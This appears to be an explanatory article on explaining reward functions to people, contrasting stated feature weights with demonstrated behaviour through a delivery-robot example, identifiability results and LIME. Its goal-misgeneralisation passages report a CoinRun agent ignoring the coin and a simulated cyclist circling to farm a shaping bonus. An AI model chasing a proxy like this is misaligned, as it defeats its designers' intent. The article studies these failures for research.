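# Feature-based and policy-based explanations of reward functions

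## Reward functions and the two ways to explain them

A reward function assigns a number to each situation an artificial agent can be in, or to each action it can take there. Engineers use reward functions to set goals for robots, game-playing programs and large language models. They plan the agent's actions or train the agent to make the total of these numbers as large as possible.

People who work with such an agent often need to know what its reward function rewards. An explanation can list the function's features and their weights, or it can show the behaviour the function leads to. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, made this distinction and used it to classify existing techniques. They call the two groups feature space and policy space techniques; plainer names are feature-based and policy-based explanations.

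### The terms

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by acting and collecting reward. Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward function. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as the square a robot stands on. An action is something the agent can do in a given state. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions that results from the agent's choices.

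The total reward of a trajectory, also called the return, is the sum of the rewards along it. Many systems use a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 to make later rewards count for less. With γ = 1, the total is a plain sum.

The Q-value of an action in a state is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows a given policy. *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Qing, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definition, which in compact form is Q(s, a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where r₀ is the reward for taking action a in state s and the later rewards come from following the policy. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best possible policy can act well by taking the action with the highest Q-value.

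What remains is the inside of the reward function. A feature is a measurable property of a situation, and a weight is the number by which the function multiplies it. The usual linear form, which Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, also use, is

R(s) = w · φ(s)

Here φ(s) is the list of feature values in state s, w is the list of weights, and the dot means that one multiplies each value by its weight and adds up the results. Because the weights stay the same from state to state, the sum over a whole trajectory τ collapses:

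R(τ) = w · φ(s₁) + w · φ(s₂) + … = w · φ(τ)

where φ(τ) adds up each feature along the way. A long run of behaviour comes down to a few running totals, one per feature.

The reward function is linear in its features, but the features can be complex. "Distance to the nearest person" may take a camera and a lot of computation to measure, but it can still enter the reward as one number with one weight.

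### A delivery robot on two maps

Suppose a robot carries parcels across a grid of squares. Its reward function gives +10 for delivering, −3 for each mud square and −1 for each step. The features are deliveries, mud squares and steps, with weights w = (10, −3, −1). Stepping onto a dry square therefore gives −1, stepping onto a muddy one gives −4, and the last step, onto the customer's doorstep, gives +9. Rewards are undiscounted.

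Two maps each offer a short route through mud and a dry way round.

| Map and route | Steps | Mud squares | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map A, short route | 4 | 2 | 10 − 6 − 4 = 0 |
| Map A, way round | 7 | 0 | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| Map B, short route | 4 | 1 | 10 − 3 − 4 = 3 |
| Map B, way round | 8 | 0 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

The robot goes round the mud on map A and through it on map B. If the policy keeps the robot on whichever route it has begun, the route totals are also the Q-values at the fork. On map A, the step towards the mud has a Q-value of 0 and the step the other way has 3. On map B, these values are 3 and 2. The weights are the same on both maps, and the robot's choice changes because the routes differ.

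### Who needs the explanation

One such person is the teacher in *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), who shows a robot how to carry a coffee cup across a cluttered table. The teacher concentrates on keeping the cup upright and not hitting anything, and passes a nearby laptop at varying distances. Afterwards the robot keeps the cup upright but moves uncomfortably close to the laptop. The teacher does care about the laptop, but a teacher who didn't could have given the same demonstrations. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, typically gives a feature low weight when demonstrations treat it inconsistently. Merker and colleagues have the robot state in words which feature it is uncertain about, so that the teacher knows what to demonstrate next.

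Sanneman and Shah started from a general version of this problem, which they call the value alignment setting. A person and an agent work towards the same reward, but only the person knows what it is, and the agent has to infer it as they go. The person would teach best by choosing examples that fill the gaps in what the agent has inferred. Keeping track of this may be too much for human memory, so Sanneman and Shah want the agent to report what it has inferred so far. Sanneman's doctoral thesis, *Transparent Value Alignment* (2023), used this two-way exchange as the framework for a larger programme of experiments.

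A designer worries instead about whether the reward function matches the intention behind it. Suppose the delivery robot's designer chose −3 to keep the robot out of mud altogether. Tests on map A would not reveal a problem, but the penalty is too weak on map B. The two routes would tie at −4 per mud square, and only a harsher penalty would send the robot round the mud. This designer can at least look up the penalty. Wehner, Oliehoek and Siebert (2024), in *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, point out that for many tasks nobody can write down a reward function that captures what people want, so engineers learn one from human preferences or demonstrations. The learning methods do not consistently extract the right function, and the result may be a neural network with no weights that a person could read as priorities.

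Auditors examine a reward function or an agent that somebody else has trained. For language models, this is often a reward model, a neural network trained on human judgements to score a model's answers. In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) object to grading reward models by accuracy alone, since a good score on a fixed set of examples can hide systematic weaknesses. They alter the inputs in ways that might occur in real use and test statistically whether the reward model's confidence in its preferences degrades. *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) starts with a language model whose objective is unknown and sets out a method for inferring that objective and estimating how uncertain the inference is. Here the auditor is trying to find out which goal the training produced, and the model's outputs may not be enough to determine it.

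### Sanneman and Shah's two families

The table gives the six techniques. The right-hand column applies each of them to the delivery robot.

| Family | Technique | What the person receives | For the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | Full reward function | Every feature and its weight | +10 per delivery, −3 per mud square, −1 per step |
| Feature-based | Feature subset | Some of the features, with their weights | +10 per delivery, −3 per mud square |
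| Feature-based | Abstraction | Several features merged into one, with a single weight | One cost per square of ground covered, muddy or dry |
| Policy-based | Trajectory demonstration | One or more runs of behaviour | The robot going round on map A |
| Policy-based | Policy summary | Short extracts from informative states | The fork on map A and the fork on map B |
| Policy-based | Reward decomposition | The value of an action, split by reward component | Map A, short route: +10 delivery, −6 mud, −4 steps |

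They keep both families because they expect each to be useful in different cases. They expect feature-based explanations to suit a reward function that a few understandable features can express. Policy-based explanations may work better when people cannot interpret the features, or when they can read the weights but cannot work out what the agent will do with them. The delivery robot's reward function is fairly easy to explain through features, because it has only three and they have everyday names. Even so, someone who has only the weights must count squares on both routes before predicting what the robot will do on map B.

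The techniques in each family suit different problems. Among feature-based explanations, stating the whole reward function is the most direct and complete option, but a subset or an abstraction is useful when there are too many features to keep in mind. An abstraction may also help when the original features mean nothing to the reader. Among policy-based explanations, a demonstration might show the best available run, the worst, or the most legible, meaning the run from which an observer could most confidently infer the goal. Summaries are for agents with so many possible states that one or two runs would miss most of their behaviour.

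From this reasoning, Sanneman and Shah predicted that feature-based techniques would give people a better understanding of a reward in simple domains, and that policy-based techniques would do so in complex ones. Complexity here covers the number of features, how interpretable each one is, and the size and kind of the environment. In the 2021 paper, they only planned the experiment. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reported a first comparison with human participants, across rewards with different numbers of features.

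They also stress that the two families share one aim. Both are meant to convey the features and weights and help the person see what they mean in action, but they do so in different forms. This view is reasonable for a linear reward, since the −6 for mud in the last row of the table is the weight of −3 times two squares. Reward decomposition resembles both families. It names the components of the reward, as a feature-based explanation would, but Sanneman and Shah place it with the policy-based techniques because it attaches those components to particular actions in particular states.

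The two kinds of explanation share an aim, but they may not leave people with the same knowledge. When Sanneman analysed several measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward matched an agent's, the measures fell into two components: feature alignment, which concerned the features and weights, and policy alignment, which concerned the behaviour. This suggests that understanding the weights does not automatically bring an understanding of the behaviour.

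The 2021 study covers only linear reward functions. This restriction matters most for feature-based explanations, because linearity makes "−3 per mud square" true on every map. If mud clogged the wheels, so that the second muddy square carried a larger penalty than the first, no single number per square would be right, and the explainer would have to add a feature or accept some error. A neural reward model has no ready-made list of readable features, so someone has to find them first. Demonstrations depend less on the form of the function because they need only an agent that can find high-reward behaviour, though a viewer may not infer the reward correctly from them.

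### Explaining a reward and explaining an agent

Most research on explaining reinforcement learning focuses on the agent and its decisions rather than the reward function. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) reviews more than 250 papers, selected up to 2024, and sorts them by whether they explain a whole policy, a particular sequence of behaviour, or a single action. Saulières treats the reward function as a means of understanding the agent, not as a separate target of explanation. Fourteen works make the agent's task readable through the reward function alone, though half of these express rewards as state machines or logical formulas and are not directly concerned with explanation. Another ten explain an action by the reward the agent expects from it, eight of them through reward decomposition. One work belongs to both groups, so together they contain 23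 distinct works. Saulières counts 88 works that put the policy itself into a readable form, such as a decision tree, and 54 that identify which features of a state led to an action.

Other taxonomies give rewards more room. Qing and colleagues give reward its own branch, next to the agent model, the state and the task, but most of the methods in it either construct an understandable reward for training or divide a team's reward among its members. Work that explains an existing reward function is rarer. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, found only a handful of attempts to understand learned rewards and considerably more work on policies. Two years later, Wehner and colleagues still knew of few such attempts.

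The same technique can serve either purpose. Saulières classifies policy summaries as explanations of a policy and reward decomposition as an explanation of an action, while Sanneman and Shah use both to explain a reward. The two purposes differ in what the viewer should infer, and the difference shows when the agent performs poorly. For example, poor training might leave the delivery robot driving through the mud on map A, for a total reward of 0 when 3 was available. A recording of that run would explain the agent correctly, since this robot does drive through mud, but it would be misleading as an explanation of the reward. A viewer who knew the other two weights and assumed that the robot was doing its best would conclude that the penalty for a mud square is at most 1.5, half the true figure, because with a larger penalty the short route would be worth less than the detour.

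The opposite error is also possible. This robot's reward function has the same weights as before, so a person who has read them and worked out the best route will wrongly expect the robot to go round. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) examined learned rewards directly in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* for a related reason. An earlier method had fitted a simplified model to the reward function and explained that model, and they worried that it would leave out the failures a safety check is meant to find.

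## What weights leave out and what behaviour leaves out

A person can't work out the delivery robot's weights from its routes alone, because many sets of weights fit the same routes. They also can't predict the routes from the weights alone, because the routes depend on the map and on how well the engineers trained the robot.

### Inequalities from observed choices

Suppose a viewer knows the features and both maps, and knows that the robot always takes the route with the highest total, but does not know the weights. Let d be the reward for a delivery, m the cost of a mud square and c the cost of a step. The true values are d = 10, m = 3 and c = 1. On map A the robot goes round, so the way round must be worth at least as much as the short route:

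d − 7c ≥ d − 2m − 4c, and therefore m ≥ 1.5c

On map B the robot crosses the mud:

d − m − 4c ≥ d − 8c, and therefore m ≤ 4c

Leaving ties aside, the two runs show that the penalty for a mud square is more than 1.5 times and less than 4 times the penalty for a step. The true figure is 3, but the runs fit 2 or 3.9 equally well.

The delivery reward drops out of both lines because every route ends in a delivery. If the robot could also stay at the depot for a total of 0, its decision to set out on map A would show that d is at least 7c. To find an upper limit on d, the viewer would have to see the robot turn down a job, such as one with an 11-step dry route and a total of −1, because no completed delivery can set that limit.

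The viewer also learns only the ratios between the weights, since multiplying all three by 100 leaves every inequality unchanged. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used a very similar delivery robot, whose weights for mud and steps are also in the ratio −3 to −1. They set the scale by convention, requiring the list of weights to have length 1.

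The general form goes back to Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, who characterised the set of all rewards for which a given policy is optimal. Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state it for linear rewards. Let μ(s, a) be the list of feature totals, discounted if need be, that the agent can expect after taking action a in state s and then following its policy. The Q-value is then w · μ(s, a). An observer who sees an optimal agent take action a when it could have taken b learns that

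w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Each inequality restricts the possible weights to one side of a plane through the origin. Several inequalities together restrict them to a wedge, and every set of weights inside the wedge explains the observed choices equally well.

Some demonstrations rule out more possible reward weights than others. In Brown and Niekum's example of a grid with six white and grey cells, one demonstration allows both colours to have the same reward, while another, starting in the top right cell, narrows the weights as much as the complete policy would. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (2024) and *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) use the inequalities that demonstrations place on the weights to judge which demonstrations will teach a person most.

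Even the complete policy leaves a wedge of possible rewards, and some of them would not necessarily lead a robot to follow that policy. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) point out that a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any policy, because every choice earns the same. Rewards on the edges of the wedge cause similar trouble. If the penalty for a mud square were equal to exactly 1.5 steps, the two routes on map A would tie, so this reward fits a robot that goes round but would not make a robot go round. To test whether a robot's reward agrees with a person's, Brown and colleagues had to exclude such cases by requiring strict inequalities.

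All this assumes that the viewer compares the robot's choice with every alternative, as the standard algorithm does. At each state along the run, the algorithm tries every other action and then lets the robot carry on as usual. Lee and colleagues doubt that people reason this way. They expect a person to consider a few alternatives, such as avoiding the mud altogether, chosen according to what the person already believes about the robot. A human viewer may therefore draw fewer inequalities than the algorithm, or different ones.

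### Potential-based shaping

So far the viewer has known which features the reward depends on. Without that knowledge, far more rewards fit the same behaviour. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, described a large family of them. Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, called a potential, and add the following to the reward for moving from state s to state s′:

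F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The best policy stays the same. To see why, add up the extra terms along a trajectory from s₀ to sₙ, discounting each one as usual:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γⁿ⁻¹[γΦ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and last states appears once with a plus and once with a minus, so it cancels. If the trajectory ends in a terminal state, the last state's term is 0, because Φ is defined as 0 there. If the trajectory goes on forever and γ is below 1, that term shrinks towards 0. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. All trajectories from the same start therefore gain or lose the same amount, and the best one doesn't change.

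For the delivery robot, let Φ be −2 times the number of steps on the shortest route from the robot's square to the doorstep. The added term is +2 for each step nearer and −2 for each step farther away. Both short routes have four steps, so Φ is −8 at the start and every total rises by 8.

| Map and route | Original total | Total with shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Map A, short route | 0 | 8 |
| Map A, way round | 3 | 11 |
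| Map B, short route | 3 | 11 |
| Map B, way round | 2 | 10 |

The robot takes the same routes as before, so nobody could tell from recordings of its best routes which of the two rewards it has. But an ordinary dry step towards the customer used to give −1 and now gives +1, and someone who saw only the second reward might think its designer valued walking for its own sake. Jenner and Gleave use the same freedom to change a reward without changing the best behaviour when they rewrite a learned reward in a simpler form.

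A viewer who knows that the reward uses only deliveries, mud squares and steps can rule out the shaped version, which needs another feature for progress towards the door. A list of features therefore helps someone watching behaviour, even without weights.

The penalty for moving away from the goal is essential. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the 1999 result, gives the example of a cyclist who loses 1 for each move and earns 100 at the goal. A designer adds a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal but no penalty for moving away. Going forward now gives +2 and going back gives −1, so without discounting the cyclist does better by circling forever than by reaching the goal. Klassen also cites a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving towards the goal and it learned to ride in circles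 around the starting point.

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse. Without further assumptions about the environment, any change to the reward other than adding potential terms or multiplying by a positive number may make the resulting policy suboptimal. So in a single known environment, other changes can also be harmless.

### What different data can tell apart

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out how far each common kind of data can narrow down the reward. For each kind, it assumes an unlimited supply and identifies the changes to the reward that would leave the data exactly the same. More data of that kind can never distinguish two rewards that differ only by such a change. Economists and statisticians call a quantity partially identifiable when perfect data narrow it down without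 determining it exactly. The table gives the main results for a fixed environment.

| Data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| All optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
| A noisy policy that takes better actions more often | Potential-based shaping; moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action |
| Total rewards of complete trajectories | Shaping with potential 0 at every start; rewards for moves the agent can never reach |
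| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Shaping with the same potential at every start; rewards for moves the agent can never reach |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards for impossible moves only |

A noisy policy is more informative about the reward function than a perfect one. At the fork on map A, a perfect robot goes round whether this gains it 3 points or 300. A robot that errs more often when the options are close in value would take the wrong turning fairly often in the first case and almost never in the second, so its error rate indicates the size of the gap. Noise in human comparisons helps for the same reason. But the learner must know the exact form of the noise, and Skalse and colleagues concede that real demonstrations rarely fit either the perfect model or the noisy one.

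Totals are also much more informative than choices. Suppose each recording of the delivery robot came with its total reward. The short route on map A would give d − 2m − 4c = 0, the short route on map B would give d − m − 4c = 3, and the way round on map A would give d − 7c = 3. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives m = 3, and the other two equations then give c = 1 and d = 10. Three scored runs therefore fix all three weights, while the two unscored choices only narrowed one ratio to between 1.5 and 4. This calculation works because the viewer knows the features; for an arbitrary reward function, totals still leave the shaping in the table's third row undetermined.

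When an action has uncertain results, two reward functions can divide reward differently among the outcomes and still produce the same behaviour. Suppose an icy ramp sends the robot left or right with equal probability. One reward function gives −1 on either side, and another gives +99 on the left and −101 on the right. Both average −1, so the robot has the same Q-values and behaves identically under both. If someone then adds a rail that always guides the robot left, the first reward function still gives −1 for the ramp, but the second gives +99.

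Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. Wherever an action has different effects in the new environment, some reward function fits the old environment as well as the true one does but gives that action any chosen average reward in the new environment. The theorem covers all data computable from Q-values, including optimal and noisy policies. It requires that the reward can depend on the state an action leads to. If the reward depends only on the current state and the action, this particular ambiguity disappears.

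The ambiguity is mostly harmless when a learner only needs an optimal policy for a fixed environment, because most of the data types Skalse and colleagues studied are enough to find one. Error-free comparisons are the exception. They rank outcomes without showing how much better one is than another, and an agent needs that information when outcomes depend on chance.

Designers of learning algorithms often resolve the remaining ambiguity with an extra assumption. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) describes the maximum-entropy approach, which assumes that demonstrations with a higher total reward are exponentially more likely. This lets the algorithm choose among the rewards that fit, but the choice is only as good as the assumption. Data from several environments are a better remedy where they are available. For example, map A gave only a lower limit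 on the penalty for mud, and map B supplied the upper limit.

### From weights to behaviour

A reader who has the weights doesn't have to infer the reward, but still has to know the map and plan a route to predict what the robot will do, as its opposite choices on maps A and B showed. If map B also had a dry courtyard that cut the trip to five steps, the robot would cross the courtyard for a total of 5. A reader who didn't know about the courtyard would wrongly expect the robot to go through the mud.

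Viewers of behaviour also need the map. Inferring m ≥ 1.5c from "the robot went round" required knowing the length of a route the robot did not take and how much mud was on it. Lee and colleagues therefore assume that the viewer knows everything about the environment except the weights.

The planning is hard for people. Lee and colleagues expect it to be especially hard when a reward has many features, or features that are hard to define, such as aggressiveness in driving. They cite a study by Sukkerd and colleagues that suggests people understand a robot's policy better when demonstrations accompany the numerical reward.

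### When the agent does not maximise its reward

Brown and colleagues call an agent rational if it does what is best under its reward. They acknowledge that assuming rationality lets an observer infer rewards from behaviour and behaviour from rewards, and extend either to new situations. The poorly trained robot that drove through the mud on map A violated this assumption. But even an agent that earns nearly full reward in training may not act rationally in situations that its training did not cover.

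The clearest case is goal misgeneralisation, where an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the one its reward encodes. In *CoinRun*, a simple platform game, the agent must reach a coin while avoiding enemies and obstacles. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents trained on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the experimenters moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level.

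Suppose three people want to understand this agent. The first watches it on training levels and cannot tell whether the reward is for getting the coin or for reaching the end, because the agent would behave the same way in either case. The second watches it on levels where the coin has been moved and correctly sees that it heads for the end, but wrongly concludes that the reward is for getting there. The third reads the reward function, which gives reward only for the coin, and wrongly expects the agent to go and get it.

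Success rates can hide the problem. *CoinRun* (2023) reports a similar experiment, with 100,000 training levels, in which the agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels. A baseline agent got it in 55.50%. According to the paper, the trained agent may plausibly have done slightly better just because it was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Presumably many of the coins lay on its way.

The training levels leave the agent with much the same ambiguity as the viewer. As long as the coin is always at the end of the level, the agent can't distinguish reward for reaching one from reward for reaching the other. Adding a few levels with the coin elsewhere may not help. If there were one such level in a thousand, an agent that ignored the coin there would lose at most a thousandth of the available reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves more generally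 that when situations that distinguish the right goal from the wrong one are rare enough, a policy with the wrong goal can be approximately optimal on average. The paper proposes training to minimize the largest shortfall from the best possible reward instead of the average shortfall, and proves that this is robust to the problem if training comes close enough to its objective.

More varied training also helps. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reproduced the effect and then spread the training coins evenly over the last fifth of each level. The resulting agent found coins anywhere in the level. It is harder to say how much variety other tasks need. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as a problem of predicting what an agent will do in unfamiliar environments from its training history and its behaviour in familiar ones. The experiments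 place agents in new environments with two objects and record which they prefer.

According to *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), an influential definition requires a policy to look goal-directed and earn low reward, but it formalises only goal-directedness and does not specify how low the reward must be.

### Familiar maps and new ones

If an agent does maximise its reward, a viewer can use the inequalities to predict some of its behaviour without knowing the weights. Someone who has seen the robot on maps A and B knows that the penalty for a mud square is between 1.5 and 4 times the penalty for a step. For every weight in that range, the robot will take a detour of one extra step to avoid one mud square, but will cross the mud if the detour takes five extra steps. The viewer can therefore predict what it will do on a new map in either case.

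Suppose the detour takes two extra steps, so the short route has four steps and one mud square, and the detour has six dry steps. The viewer can't predict the route, because the robot would cross the mud if the penalty equalled 1.8 steps but go round if it equalled 2.2. A reader of the weights can compare 10 − 3 − 4 = 3 with 10 − 6 = 4 and see that the robot will go round. Behaviour is enough when every reward function that still fits it leads to the same choice, as on the maps the viewer has already seen. Otherwise, the viewer needs the weights or a more informative demonstration.

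Brown and colleagues prove that if the tester can construct the environments, watching the robot's policy in just two of them can establish whether it is aligned with the tester's reward across an infinite family of environments. Few people who need an explanation can build such environments, so they usually need the weights when the setting is new. But relying on the weights alone is risky. For predicting what the *CoinRun* agent will do when the coin has moved, one recording from such a level is more useful than the whole reward function.

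## Stating the whole reward function or a subset of its features

The delivery robot's full reward function fits on one line: +10 per delivery, −3 per mud square, and −1 per step. This line specifies everything about the weights that the robot's routes on maps A and B did not determine, including the exact ratio between the mud and step penalties.

The reader still has to know how the robot measures each feature, for example whether crossing the same mud square twice counts once or twice. If the designer discounts later rewards, the reader also needs the discount factor, which is not one of the weights.

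Sanneman and Shah see three weaknesses in full statements: there may be too many features, the features may be unreadable, and the reader may be unable to turn the weights into a plan. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, also warn against long lists of weights, in their case for classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into categories. If hundreds or thousands of features contribute to a prediction, they argue, people won't understand it even if they can inspect every weight. (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah later studied the mental workload of such explanations.)

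### Units and the size of a weight

Even a short list of readable features can mislead, because the size of a weight depends on the unit of its feature. If a step takes 10 seconds, the designer could write the penalty of −1 per step as −0.1 per second. The way round on map A takes 70 seconds, so the robot still loses 7 points there and behaves as before. But a reader who compares the two lists could conclude that time matters a tenth as much in the second.

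The same thing happens with any feature. Multiplying a feature by k and dividing its weight by k leaves their product unchanged:

(w / k) × (kφ) = wφ

Some features have no common unit. In Merker and colleagues' coffee-cup task, one feature is the robot's horizontal distance from the laptop and another is how upright the cup is. Equal weights on these two would not show that they influence the robot's path equally. Merker and colleagues had a related difficulty when they used a feature's variance across demonstrations to judge whether the teacher had paid attention to it, because a variance that is high for one feature may be normal for another. They therefore simulated demonstrators who optimised each feature and demonstrators who ignored it, and compared the observed variance with the variance in both simulations.

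A feature's weight also depends on which other features are listed. Every square the robot enters is either dry or muddy, so the designer could drop the steps feature and write +10 per delivery, −4 per muddy square and −1 per dry square without changing any totals. The −3 in the original list is the extra penalty for mud over dry ground, while the −4 is the whole penalty for entering a muddy square. Someone who sees only the weight for mud can't tell which of the two it is.

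An exchange rate between features is safer to state than a single weight because it doesn't depend on the overall scale of the weights. For example, "The robot will walk up to three extra steps, or 30 seconds, to avoid one mud square" stays true if every weight is doubled.

### Choosing features under a display budget

An explainer that can show only a few features has to rank them. Suppose the delivery robot also loses 50 points per collision, and the explainer can show two of its four features. No route on map A or map B involves a collision. The last two columns of the table show each feature's weight multiplied by the difference in that feature between the two routes, ignoring signs.

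| Feature | Weight | Weight × difference, map A | Weight × difference, map B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | −50 | 0 | 0 |
| Delivery | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| Mud square | −3 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 |
| Step | −1 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 1 × 4 = 4 |

Ranking features by weight selects collisions and deliveries, which don't help predict the route because the two routes don't differ in either. If features are ranked by weight times the difference between the routes, mud and steps are selected instead. This also shows why the robot goes around the mud on map A, where mud counts for 6 points and steps for 3, and through it on map B, where steps count for 4 and mud for 3. The choice of units no longer affects the ranking, since 0.1 points per second times 30 seconds is still 3 points.

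This ranking holds only for the routes compared. Ribeiro and colleagues note that features with a large influence on a model overall may have little influence near a particular case, and vice versa. On a map C, the robot can take a dry but crowded corridor of 4 steps, with a one-in-ten chance of a collision, or a quiet route of 6 steps. In the corridor it loses 2 fewer points to steps but an average of 5 more to collisions, so it takes the quiet route. An explainer might average the products across maps to treat them all fairly. With 99 maps like A and one like C, mud would average 5.94, steps 2.99 and collisions 0.05. Collisions would then drop off the list, though a safety auditor would probably want to see them first.

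An explanation could instead include only the features that people expect to matter. Merker and colleagues asked a language model which of eight features a typical person would consider necessary for the coffee-cup task, so that the robot would not waste its teacher's time with questions about the fork or the bowl. This filter is sensible for a robot choosing what to ask, but it would be a poor one for an auditor, because a faulty reward may depend on a feature nobody expected.

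### Prototypes and their important features

Sanneman and Shah took the idea of showing a feature subset partly from research on classification. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) divides a dataset into groups and describes each group by a set of important features and a prototype, which is an actual member of the dataset. In a collection of recipes, for example, the model found a group with the prototype "Generic Chili Recipe" and the important features beer, chili powder and tomato.

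The model begins with an imagined procedure for producing the data:

1. For each group, pick one observation at random as the prototype.
2. Mark each feature as important to the group with a fixed probability q.
3. Give every possible value of a feature a score of λ. If the feature is important, raise the score of the prototype's own value to λ(1 + c). Higher scores make a value more likely within the group.
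4. Produce each observation by drawing its feature values from one group or a mixture of groups.

In an illustration with cartoon faces, Kim and colleagues set λ to 1 and c to 50. If a face could have three colours and colour were important to a group, the prototype's colour would score 51 and the other two would score 1 each. On average, 96% (51/53) of the group's faces would then have the prototype's colour. If colour were unimportant, each colour would appear on a third of the faces on average.

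Given the data, the algorithm has to find groups, prototypes and important features that could plausibly have produced them. It uses Gibbs sampling, which repeatedly redraws each of these based on the current values of the others. With handwritten digits, some of the important features it found were blank areas. For instance, a 7 has no ink on the left, where a 9 would have its loop.

Kim and colleagues tested the prototypes on 24 people, who had to assign recipes to groups from the recipes' ingredients alone. For half the questions, participants saw the ingredients of each group's prototype. For the other half, they saw each group's top ingredients according to latent Dirichlet allocation, a standard method that describes groups by probability distributions. Participants were right 85.9% of the time with prototypes and 71.3% with top ingredients, and took about as long either way. The experimenters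 did not mark the important ingredients in the prototypes, so the result is good evidence for showing people whole examples but leaves open whether pointing out a feature subset helps.

This model would need some changes to explain rewards, because it finds features that the members of a group share, and these need not be the features that raise or lower reward. If every recorded delivery took place on a weekday, the day of the week would be a shared feature with a weight of 0. The number of mud squares might vary a lot within the same group and still have a weight of −3. An explainer would have to group the robot's runs by their reward or by the choice the robot made. It would also have to give the sign and size of each weight, because a reward is a number rather than a category like a class label.

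### The pick step of LIME

Sanneman and Shah planned to base their feature-subset technique on the work of Ribeiro and colleagues, whose method LIME explains a classifier one prediction at a time. To explain why a classifier assigned a document to a category, LIME removes words at random, records how the output changes, and fits a small linear model to the results, counting altered versions more heavily the closer they are to the original document. The resulting explanation is a short list of words with weights.

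A person who wants to judge the whole classifier can look at only so many of these explanations. The pick step chooses which ones to show, given a budget of B documents. It starts from a table W with a row for each document and a column for each word, where Wᵢⱼ is the size of word j's weight in the explanation of document i. The importance of a word is the square root of its column total:

Iⱼ = √(W₁ⱼ + W₂ⱼ + … + Wₙⱼ)

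The coverage of a set of documents is the sum of Iⱼ over all words that appear in at least one of their explanations, with each word counted once. Finding the best set of B documents is computationally hard, so the algorithm adds one document at a time, always the one that raises coverage most. This method achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

The weights of a linear reward function are the same everywhere, so they don't need to be estimated locally, and a table of weights alone would be of little use. LIME can use weights because each word is either present or absent, but the delivery robot's features are counts. The natural replacement is to multiply each weight by the difference in that feature's count between the robot's options. The table below does this with a row for each choice the robot faces, including the three maps and a decision between staying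 at the depot and accepting a delivery that takes 7 dry steps.

| Choice | Deliveries | Mud | Steps | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0 | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| Map B | 0 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Map C | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Accept the job or stay | 10 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Importance | 3.16 | 3 | 4 | 2.24 |

The algorithm first picks the job decision, which covers deliveries and steps for a total of 7.16. Map A or map B would then add 3 for mud, and map C would add 2.24 for collisions. If the algorithm picks map A next, it picks map C third. The selection includes collisions even though they appear in only one row, and it would still include them if the table held 99 copies of map A, because repeated features add no coverage.

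However, map B now counts as adding nothing, because mud and steps are already covered. This is a serious fault, because without map B a viewer has no upper limit on the penalty for mud. The pick step would have to count what a choice reveals about the weights, not just which features it involves. The display would also need plus and minus signs, which the table of absolute values leaves out.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested the pick step with a classifier that sorted online posts into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94.0% of the test posts but only 57.3% of a new set of web pages, because it relied on accidental clues such as the word "Posting" in message headers. A second version, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6% on the test posts and 69.0% on the web pages. Participants saw six explained posts for the two versions, with up to six words in each explanation, and judged which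 version would work better in the real world. They chose correctly more often when the pick step had selected the posts than when the posts were selected at random. In another experiment, participants marked words for the classifier to ignore. They marked 200 words on average with the pick step and 157 with random selection, and the pick step led to classifiers that did better on the new web pages.

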